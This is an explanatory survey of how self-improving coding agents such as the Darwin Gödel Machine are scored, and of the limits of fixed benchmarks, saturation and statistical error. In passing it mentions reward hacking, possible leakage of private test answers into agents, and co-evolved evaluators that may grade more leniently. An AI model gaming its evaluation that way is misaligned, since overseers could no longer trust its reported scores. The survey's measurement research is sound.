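# Evaluating open-ended self-improving agents: what fixed benchmarks measure and what they miss

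## Self-improving agents and how they are scored

A self-improving agent is an AI system that changes itself based on its own experience and keeps those changes for later tasks. Most current examples are coding agents, programs built around a large language model that read a software project, edit its files and run commands. They can rewrite themselves when given their own source code as the project. Researchers usually test these agents on a benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and report how much the score rose from the first version to the best later one. Such benchmarks work well for comparing finished systems. A system that has spent two weeks changing itself in response to the benchmark's own tasks is harder to measure, especially if the tasks or the scoring change during that time.

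### Model, harness and agent

A language model on its own turns text into text and keeps nothing between calls. To make it act, developers wrap it in a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that determine what text the model receives, which of its outputs run as commands, and when the work stops. An agent is the model together with its harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), $\Sigma$ is the harness, and $t$ is the point in time, since either part may change.

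A self-improving agent can change its weights, its memory, its harness code and the procedure that makes these changes. To change its weights, the agent attempts problems, and a training run updates the model on the successful attempts. This takes a lot of time and compute, and it alters the model's behaviour everywhere. Memory takes less of both to change. It is part of the harness, but its contents can grow after every task while the harness code stays the same. The agent can also rewrite that code, for instance by adding a tool, rewording a prompt or inserting a check before it submits an answer. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "improver" for the procedure that makes the changes, which it defines as the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies modifications. Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, requires the improver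 to get better too, and rising task scores do not demonstrate that. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes optimising a system repeatedly from improving its capacity to improve.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) requires that the change come from the agent's own experience and that it persist. A coding agent that reads an error message and repairs its patch does not meet this definition unless it also stores the lesson and loads it for later tasks. Swapping in a newer model may improve the agent, but it does not count either, because the change comes from an engineer rather than the agent's experience.

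### The improvement loop

Many systems that rewrite their own harness run much the same loop, starting from a seed agent, the version that exists before any self-improvement. In each iteration, the system chooses a parent from the versions so far, collects records of tasks the parent failed, and proposes a change. It then applies the change to produce a child, scores the child on a benchmark, and keeps or discards it.

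The Darwin Gödel Machine is described in detail here because several later systems build on it. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Practical coding agents can't produce such proofs, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. The agent changes its own code, and the new version is scored on a benchmark. Their seed agent was deliberately simple, with a fixed-weight language model, a tool for running shell commands, and an editor that could only display or overwrite whole files. Each run lasted 80 iterations.

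**Choosing a parent.** The system keeps an archive of earlier versions and draws parents from it at random, with unequal odds. An agent with benchmark score $\alpha$ and $n$ children that can still edit code gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}.$$

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few working children. A childless agent gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and about 0.05 if it solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight also falls to about 0.05, so the search picks less-used agents more often. The search excludes agents with a perfect score because they have no failures left to learn from.

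**Collecting failures and proposing a change.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks in the experiment, it also receives the private tests that decide whether a solution passes, along with their results. The parent never sees these tests while it works on a task. o1 must suggest one general improvement, worded as a request that a software engineer could carry out, and the parent then implements it in its own code. This process could leak answers to particular tasks into the agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of hard-coded solutions. This is evidence against crude cheating, but weaker evidence against subtler tuning to the tasks.

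**Scoring the child.** Testing is expensive, so it happens in stages. Every child first attempts 10 tasks, and those that show they can edit code attempt 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's top two attempts another 140, for 200 in total. On Polyglot, the second benchmark, a child must solve over 40% of the first 10 tasks to reach the next 50, which are the last stage.

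A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it does not beat its parent. A low score only reduces its chance of becoming a parent later. The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two versions that scored below their parents.

The best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the seed agent. On the Polyglot tasks used in the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran both agents on all of Polyglot, where the seed agent scored 14.2% and the best agent scored 30.7%. The changes behind these gains included an editor that could show selected lines and replace a single string, and a workflow that tried a task several times and used a model to pick the best attempt.

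To find out which parts of the loop did the work, the same experiment ran reduced versions:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Seed agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most informative about self-improvement. The agents under test still changed, but the agent editing them stayed at its original level, and the result was 11 points lower on SWE-bench. This suggests that better coding agents also made better edits to themselves, though the strength of the evidence depends on how much runs vary. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the Polyglot result is fairly stable. Repeating the SWE-bench result is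 harder because each run takes about two weeks and costs about $22,000.

These scores are now out of date. The SWE-bench agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and in February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended moving to a different benchmark because tasks had leaked into training data. The loop itself is still in use. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several related systems, including SICA, a coding agent that edits its own code base, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share experience as they evolve and keeps the staged testing. In the original design, people wrote the step that turns failures into instructions, and the agent could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts that step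 inside the code that the agent may edit.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent successor, lets an agent compare several attempts, including some by agents from other branches of the archive, before editing itself. It withholds the private tests. With the model's weights fixed, the agent improved from 50.8% to about 93% on Polyglot and from 68.3% to 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. Its seed used a newer model and began well above where the Darwin Gödel Machine finished. The 10-point gain and the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain start from such different levels that comparing them gives little evidence of which method improves agents better.

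Even these systems have parts the agent cannot change. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the agent can rewrite all the source code that runs it, but a fixed interface calls the model, executes the commands and records the run. The Darwin Gödel Machine likewise could not edit its archive rules, its method of choosing parents or its benchmark.

### What a benchmark score contains

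Most of this work uses SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it consists of 500 problems reported on GitHub, taken from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project and the report and must change the code to fix the problem. It passes if the tests that failed before the change now succeed and the others still do. Polyglot has 225 tasks in six programming languages. Most tasks require writing a solution from scratch in one file.

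An agent's score depends partly on which tasks are chosen. The first two stages of the Darwin Gödel Machine's testing use 60 SWE-bench tasks, all from Django and Sphinx, two of the benchmark's 12 projects. The other 140 tasks come from Django and Astropy. The number of tasks also limits the score's precision, and ten tasks are enough to identify a broken agent but too few to rank two good ones. If the tasks were a random draw and the agent's true success rate were 50%, the standard error would be about 16 percentage points with 10 tasks, 6.5 with 60 and 3.5 with 200.

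Language models also give different outputs on different runs, so testers may let an agent try each task several times and average the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains the two usual ways to report this. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that the agent solves on a first attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a single task with success probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

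$$\text{pass@}1 = p, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. Two agents can have the same pass@1 and behave very differently. Suppose one always solves half the tasks and never the other half, while a second has an even chance on every task. Both score 50% at pass@1. At pass@10 the first still scores 50% and the second 99.9%.

Polyglot's public leaderboard reports a "pass@2" in which the agent sees test feedback before its second try, so the two attempts are not independent and the formula does not apply. The Darwin Gödel Machine's figures are pass@1, but one of the improvements it discovered was to make several attempts internally and submit the one chosen by a model. This still counts as pass@1 because only one answer is graded. Its better agents cost more to run than the seed agent, though the most expensive were not always the best.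 A pass@1 score does not include this cost, so readers see it only if the tester reports it separately.

A score reflects both the model and its harness, so a very low one may reveal little about the model. In one *Hyperagents* experiment, the agent had to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper. The seed scored 0.0 because its output was in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the early improvement to learning the format. The computer used for testing can also affect scores. Anthropic found a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources.

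### One benchmark, two jobs

Machine-learning researchers commonly divide their tasks into three groups. Training tasks provide the feedback from which a system learns. Researchers use validation tasks to choose among the candidates that training has produced, and they set test tasks aside until that choice is final. The reported score comes from the test tasks. In the strict sense, held-out tasks are those that gave no feedback to the improvement process and played no part in choosing the final agent. Validation tasks are not held-out in this sense, even if the agent has never seen them, because researchers used them to choose it.

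*Hyperagents* uses the full division into training, validation and test tasks for predicting paper acceptance, where Zhang and colleagues expected agents to overfit, or pick up quirks of the training examples. In another experiment, the agent writes reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's behavior. The agent is trained on getting the robot to walk forward, then tested on getting it to raise its torso as high as possible. That takes a jump, so a reward function tuned to walking won't work. This experiment has no validation tasks, so training scores determine the winner.

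The Darwin Gödel Machine uses the same benchmark to guide its search and to report its result. Changes to an agent are based on tasks it failed, and its score sets the odds that it becomes a parent. Scores also determine which agent is reported as the best. On SWE-bench, no tasks were held out from this process for the headline score. The Polyglot experiment had no validation tasks either, but its run on the full benchmark is more informative because most of the 225 tasks had not been used in the search. The best agent scored 30.7% on the full benchmark and 38.0% on the search tasks, while the seed agent scored almost the same on both.

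### What can move during measurement

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only its agent during a run, not the benchmark tasks or their tests. A rise from 20% to 50% therefore means that the agent solved more of the same tasks, whether or not those tasks were well chosen.

The tasks can change as well. The survey by Liu and colleagues treats an agent's environment, including its tasks and their difficulty, as something a system may modify. An agent that solves 60% of its tasks in both March and June may have improved a great deal if the June tasks were harder, or not at all if they were different but no harder.

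The evaluator can also change, whether it is a set of tests, a model that grades answers or an opponent in a game. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system cited in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), evolves agents and their evaluators together. If a score rises then, the work may have improved or the grading may have become more lenient. Rescoring the old answers with the new evaluator, if they were saved, would help to distinguish the two.

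## Adaptive capability and how it differs from current performance

Adaptive capability is how much and how fast an agent improves on unfamiliar tasks for a given amount of experience and computation. A benchmark score from a single moment does not measure how well the agent learns from experience.

To put this more exactly, let $S_T(e,c)$ be a system's expected score on fresh tasks of kind $T$ after $e$ units of experience with such tasks and $c$ units of computation spent learning from them. Current performance is the starting value, $S_T(0,0)$. Adaptive capability lies in the gain

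$$G_T(e,c) = S_T(e,c) - S_T(0,0),$$

averaged over kinds of task that neither the system nor its developers had prepared for. A unit of experience might be one practice problem with feedback, or one game. A fair comparison gives two systems the same $e$ and $c$, and the result can depend on the amounts. One system may be ahead after ten practice problems and behind after a thousand.

An agent is skilled if it starts out performing well on one kind of task, and it has breadth of skill if it does so on many kinds. Neither implies that its performance will improve. A chatbot that answers questions about law, chemistry and cooking has breadth even if it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next.

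Producing better successors is a separate ability from adapting to new tasks. An agent with a good memory tool might learn a new card game in a few rounds but still break its own code when it tries to edit it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) points out that recursive improvement in the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on coding performance and self-modification ability improving together.

### Measuring a gain

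Systems rarely start at the same level of performance, so a measure of learning has to account for where each one starts. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compares twin copies of a language model with different training histories. The experiment trains each copy toward a new target and measures its performance after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 updates. The gain is the average of the later measurements minus the measurement at 0 updates.

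Plain subtraction works against systems that start near the top, because they have little room to rise. Tu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*, divide by the room that remains:

$$\Delta = \frac{S_{\max} - S_{\text{base}}}{1 - S_{\text{base}}}.$$

An agent that goes from 20% to 60% and one that goes from 60% to 80% both score 0.5 on this measure, though the first gained twice as many points. Neither this measure nor the raw point gain is right for every purpose, and the choice between them can change which agent ranks higher.

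A score can also rise through luck. If an agent is scored on its best attempt so far, more attempts will raise the score even when the agent learns nothing. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run that could build on earlier work or as a series of independent restarts. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, against 36.1 for the best of the restarts, so making more attempts does not explain all of the improvement.

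### Chollet's measure of intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) formalized the idea of scoring learning instead of skill. It defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks. Chollet argued that developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, but the resulting system may be useless on the next task. A measure should therefore relate a system's skill to the data and knowledge used to produce it.

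In Chollet's framework, a system trains on a task and then outputs a "skill program", a frozen solver for that task, such as a finished chess program. The framework attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that produced it.

The formula uses algorithmic complexity. $H(s)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs $s$, and $H(s \mid r)$ is the length of the shortest program that does so when it receives $r$ as input. Let $Sol$ be the shortest skill program that reaches a required skill level on the task, and $IS_t$ the state of the learning system at step $t$. Three quantities follow, each relative to the length of the solution:

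- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system contains before training: $P = \dfrac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that arrives during training: $E = \dfrac{1}{H(Sol)} \sum_t \big[ H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t, data_t) \big]$.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution missing from both the starting system and $TrainSol$, the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples: $GD = \dfrac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$.

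Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees $x=-0.75$ labelled "false" and $x=0.15$ labelled "true". One of the simplest rules that fits is "true if $x>0$". If the next point is $x=-0.1$ with the label "true", this rule fails, but a longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The task is difficult in his sense because the shortest program that fits the training examples fails on the new point.

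The intelligence of the system is then

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right].$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the required skill on task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value placed on reaching it. The sum runs over the courses of training $C$ that bring the system to that skill, each weighted by its probability $p_C$.

Suppose two systems have priors of 0.1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.3. If one needs 0.5 units of experience and the other needs 0.9, their scores are $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$ and $0.3/1.0 = 0.3$. A third system has the complete solution built in, so its generalisation difficulty is zero. Its score is therefore also zero, even though it performs the task perfectly.

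Only information that is new to the system counts as experience. If a fast learner absorbs everything it needs in ten steps, the next 90 repetitive steps add nothing to its total experience. All 100 steps count for a slow learner that needs them.

No general procedure computes algorithmic complexity, so the formula serves as a guide for designing tests. Chollet recommends comparing systems that can learn the same tasks, can reach the same skill threshold and start with similar knowledge. The best of these is the one that needs the least experience. The condition about starting knowledge is hard to meet for self-improving agents. Two versions from one run may share model weights, but if one version's harness has adapted to SWE-bench for two weeks, that experience counts as prior knowledge on its next task.

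Chollet's measure differs from adaptive capability in two ways. It leaves out computation, which he lists as a possible addition along with time, energy and risk. It also assumes, for simplicity, that a system starts each new task with a blank state, whereas a self-improving agent carries lessons forward. He notes that the definitions can be extended to lifelong learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. That weaker claim is enough to justify measuring adaptive capability.

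### The argument against fixed benchmarks

The argument that fixed benchmarks cannot measure adaptive capability has four premises:

1. Adaptive capability concerns how performance changes with experience.
2. One score on a fixed set of tasks reflects performance at one time.
3. Two agents can have the same score and different adaptive capability.
4. Repeating the same test over time does not repair this, because of saturation, selection on the test, environment-specific gains and changing tasks.

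Suppose two agents each solve 60% of a benchmark. Agent A has scored 60% since its release and has never changed. Agent B began at 20% and reached 60% by rewriting its harness. We cannot tell from their current scores which agent learns better.

Their histories don't establish which agent is the better learner, although B looks like it. A may have stayed at 60% because its developers gave it no memory and no way to edit itself. B may have reached the limit of what its model can do, or may have learned tricks that work only on this benchmark. To compare them, a tester could give both agents the same way to store lessons, the same new kind of task and the same budget. If both started at 30% on the new tasks and A reached 55% while B reached 40%, A would have the greater adaptive capability on those tasks, even though its earlier scores stayed flat.

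Real models show a similar split. *EvaLearn* (2025) gives language models 648 problems of six types, arranged in 182 sequences of seven related problems. In one condition, a model solves each problem separately. In another, it works through a sequence and sees its earlier answers with detailed feedback from a grading model. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 54.3% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.7% when solving problems separately. With feedback, o3-mini rose to 64.8% and DeepSeek-R1 fell to 46.4%, which put o3-mini 18.4 points ahead. DeepSeek-R1's fall may partly reflect trouble with long prompts, since the feedback accumulates in the prompt.

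The first three premises are therefore well supported, but they show only that one score is not enough. A tester can still use fixed tasks by running them more than once. In the benchmark from *EvoTest* (2025), an agent plays the same text adventure several times in a row, starting from an identical state each time. Because the game does not change, a sustained rise in the score reflects a change in the agent.

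A fixed benchmark can also require learning within each task. Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of coloured-grid puzzles. Each shows an average of 3.3 pairs of input and output grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Of the 600 evaluation puzzles, 200 are private so that developers can't prepare for them. ARC is meant to test learning from few examples, as is its interactive successor, ARC-AGI-3.

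The stronger conclusion, that fixed benchmarks cannot measure adaptive capability even when repeated, depends on the fourth premise. If agents A and B both reach 98%, the benchmark can show almost no further learning. If a search tries 80 versions and keeps the top scorer, part of that score is luck and part may be tuning to the test. Gains may also depend on features of one environment and disappear in others. And if an agent's users, tools or opponents change, an old test may still measure the old tasks accurately while the agent faces different ones. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this case, arguing that a fixed criterion exposes a search to saturation, biased judges and reward hacking (raising the score without doing the intended work).

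These claims may hold for some benchmarks and searches but not others. A test that is far from saturated, and whose tasks were not used in the search, could measure an agent's improvement on that kind of task quite well.

### Do high scorers produce better successors?

Most searches over self-modifying agents favour high scorers as parents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* argues that modifying one's own code is a coding task, so better coding results demonstrate a greater capacity for self-improvement. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found a weak relationship between the two.

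Their system takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley and his notion of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity as the expected performance of the agent that would be chosen from its clade at the end of the search. Since nobody can observe that in advance, they estimate it by pooling the test results of every member so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} s(a')}{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} \big(s(a') + f(a')\big)},$$

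where $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$, and $s$ and $f$ are numbers of solved and failed tasks. Suppose one agent solves 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solve 8 of 20 each. Its clade has solved 28 of 60, or 47%. A weaker agent solves 8 of 20, but its two children solve 14 each, which makes 36 of 60, or 60%. A search guided by individual scores would favour the first agent over the second, while the clade estimate favours the second.

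To compare the two guides, Wang, Piękos and colleagues took the finished family trees from three systems and recorded the best score among each agent's descendants. They correlated this score with the quantity each system had used to choose parents. For SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, that was the agent's own score. For the Huxley-Gödel Machine, it was the clade estimate, calculated without the agent's own results or the whole branch containing the best descendant, so that the prediction could not include the result it was meant to predict. The weighted correlations give more weight to predictions based on more test results.

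| Predictor of the best descendant's score | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade estimate (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

Based on the squared correlations, an agent's own score accounts for roughly 7% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score. The clade estimate predicts that score better, but it also uses results from other descendants, whereas an agent's own score is available before it has any. The two measures are identical for an agent without children, so the clade estimate is no better at identifying promising new agents. There are also fewer independent observations than agents, because all ancestors of a run's best agent share it as their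 best descendant.

The practical benefit was clearer in processor time than in final scores. Both systems started from the same agent, which scored 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 hours of processor time and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231, though part of that difference came from running steps in parallel.

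A more recent experiment held the modification procedure constant. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the final agents from four improvement methods, all running GPT-5.4, and arranged them into four pools of four. The pools covered two benchmarks, banking tasks and terminal tasks, and two harnesses, one whose source code the agents could edit and one that allowed changes only to outer parts such as prompts and skills. Each of the 16 parents produced three children through the same procedure. A parent's improvability was its children's average test score minus its own score. They then calculated how often three existing selection rules would have picked the most improvable parent in each pool. Picking at random would succeed 25% of the time.

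| Pool | Existing rules picked the most improvable parent | Average gain from that parent |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, editable source | 17.5% | −2.0 points |
| Banking, outer parts only | 8.8% | +19.6 points |
| Terminal, editable source | 59.5% | +4.0 points |
| Terminal, outer parts only | 55.7% | +1.5 points |

The rules did worse than chance on banking tasks and much better than chance on terminal tasks. They did worst in the pool where the choice mattered most. In the first pool, even the best parent's children scored lower on average than the parent did.

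The highest-scoring parent was not the most improvable in any of the four pools. This result is not decisive, because it would occur with probability $(3/4)^4$, or about 32%, if scores and improvability were unrelated. The gain measure is also biased against high scorers because it subtracts the parent's own score, so if a parent scored well by luck, its children will appear to have gained less. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's analysis avoids this bias by using the descendants' scores rather than their gain over the parent. Both experiments are evidence against treating the current score as a reliable guide to successors' performance, but neither shows that it carries no information.

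### The common factor in benchmark scores

A defender of fixed benchmarks could argue that two systems with the same test score seldom differ in how they learn, even though they can. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

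Factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain such correlations, supports the same conclusion. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a share of 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% typical of the general factor in human intelligence tests. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explained almost 70%, although up to three factors were distinguishable from noise.

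If learning ability depends on the same factor as static test scores, a cheap static test would rank systems by learning ability nearly as well as an expensive learning experiment. The static test might do better, because a learning experiment measures gain, which is the difference between two noisy scores. With 200 tasks and a success rate near 50%, a single score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, while the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 5.

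Some direct evidence supports this. Tu and colleagues let models retry the same problem up to 20 times, using their own feedback on earlier attempts, and compared each model's starting accuracy with the share of the remaining possible improvement it achieved. The correlation averaged 0.50 across five benchmarks. It was 0.97 and 0.83 on two coding benchmarks but only 0.33 and 0.24 on two mathematics benchmarks. With only about eight models, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.7 to be distinguishable from zero, so the support comes mainly from the coding results. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) measured improvement from using tools rather than from learning. Across 28 models, it found a correlation of 0.69 between the quality of models' research ideas without tools and their improvement with tools. The strongest quarter of models gained 0.76 points on average, and the weakest quarter lost 0.18.

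Other studies found little connection between static ability and learning ability. *EvaLearn* reports that the two are not strongly correlated. Its published results for nine models give a correlation of about −0.4 between accuracy without experience and the gain from feedback, or −0.3 with the normalisation that Tu and colleagues use. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, and neither supports the idea that stronger models learn more. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that scores on its learning benchmark overlapped with some existing tests but had almost no correlation with others. In the word-based games in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), models improved more slowly than people did, however well they scored on static benchmarks.

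Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the models had to learn. Tu and colleagues measured how well a model repairs its answer to one problem, whereas *EvaLearn* measured whether work on one problem helps with the next, which is closer to what a self-improving agent does. A factor analysis of static tests cannot settle the question, because none of those tests measures learning. Epoch AI's single capability scale includes two versions of ARC among its 59 benchmarks, but their inclusion does not show how well they fit the scale.

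The size of the common factor also depends on which models and tests are analyzed. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes only about half the variance to it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one earlier study that found three factors and another that found a general factor explaining 65.6% of the variance. Epoch AI also cautions that correlations are higher when the data span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

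That caution matters a great deal for self-improving agents, because successive versions from one run may share the same model and differ only in their harness. They would then lack most of the variation that produces the common factor. A static score may well be a fair guide to which of two model generations will learn better, at least on coding tasks. When choosing among versions of one agent, however, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 are more relevant than the 0.73 between benchmarks.

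## Benchmark saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the systems that people want to compare. High scores alone do not mean a benchmark is saturated, since two agents that solve 97% and 99% of 10,000 tasks are easy to rank. Ten agents that solve between 76% and 80% of 500 tasks may be harder to rank. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use "saturation" only for ties near the highest score a benchmark allows. They call ties at lower scores "stagnation", though they add that the two are hard to distinguish in practice.

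Scores can bunch together for several reasons. The systems may have solved nearly all the tasks. The scoring may be too coarse, as when a pass-or-fail test gives equal credit to a program that barely meets a time limit and one that runs ten times faster. Label errors, meaning wrong reference answers or faulty tests, can limit scores regardless of ability. If 10% of the tasks reject correct solutions, even a perfect agent may score only about 90%. Or the differences between systems may be smaller than the chance variation in their scores.

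Contamination, the leaking of test items or their solutions into a model's training data, is a separate problem from saturation. It raises scores, but they can still differ widely if some models were trained on more of the answers than others. Benchmarks with secret tasks can also saturate. When a self-improving agent's weights stay fixed, every version has the same leaked knowledge, so contamination raises the seed agent's score along with its descendants'. It could still inflate the gain if a rewritten prompt draws out more of the memorized material.

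### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks and recorded 14 properties of each, including its age, its size and how its creators wrote the questions. To measure saturation, they compared the score of the best model, $s_1$, with that of the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of test items. $R$ is the gap divided by an estimate of its noise, so $S$ is near 1 when the top five are tied and near 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an $S$ of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

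The exact count of 29 saturated benchmarks depends on the formula's unusual use of $\sqrt{n}$ as a divisor, where the standard calculation uses $n$. The square root is meant to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, but it greatly overstates the noise. With 10,000 items and scores of 90% and 88%, the index $S$ is about 0.8, which counts as saturated, although the standard calculation puts the two models 4.5 standard errors apart. Switching to $n$ kept the benchmarks in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation class, out of five. The index also has no term for the distance to the ceiling, so the 29 include benchmarks that have stagnated at low scores.

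Hiding the test data made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Benchmarks curated by experts, including Chollet's ARC, were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older overall, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of curation from that of age. Saturation rose modestly with age, from 42.9% of benchmarks from the last two years to 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower $S$ for a larger $n$ at any given gap.

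### The error in a score near the ceiling

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks. Suppose an agent solves 90% of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool, which gives a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{89}} \approx 3.2 \text{ percentage points.}$$

If a second agent has about the same standard error and the two results are independent, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{3.2^2 + 3.2^2} \approx 4.5$ points. To be significant at the usual 95% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 times that, or 8.8 points. Only an agent that solves 88 or 89 tasks is therefore significantly better than one that solves 80. Even a perfect score is not significantly better than solving 85 tasks (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.12).

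The standard error is smaller near the ceiling than at a pass rate of 50%, where it is 5.3 points, but the room for improvement shrinks faster. That room is 3.4 times the smallest detectable difference at a pass rate of 50%, but only 1.1 times at 90%.

The formula also fails when an agent solves all 89 tasks. It gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent's true success rate were certain to be 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval, which remains reliable on small tests. For a perfect score on 89 tasks, that interval runs from 95.9% to 100%. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

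A tester can narrow the error by giving both agents the same tasks and comparing them task by task. A benchmark that happens to contain many easy tasks then helps both agents, and much of that luck cancels out. Repeated runs reduce a different kind of noise, the variation in one agent's results on the same task. With $K$ runs per task, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{2}{n}\left[(1-\rho)V + \frac{W}{K}\right],$$

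where $V$ is the variance of the agents' success rates across tasks, $W$ is the average variance between runs of one task, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two agents' success rates. At 90%, $V$ and $W$ add up to 0.09. If each contributes half and $\rho$ is 0.8, the 89 tasks can detect these differences:

| Comparison | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Overall scores, one run per task | 8.8 points |
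| Task by task, one run | 6.8 points |
| Overall scores, five runs | 6.8 points |
| Task by task, five runs | 3.9 points |

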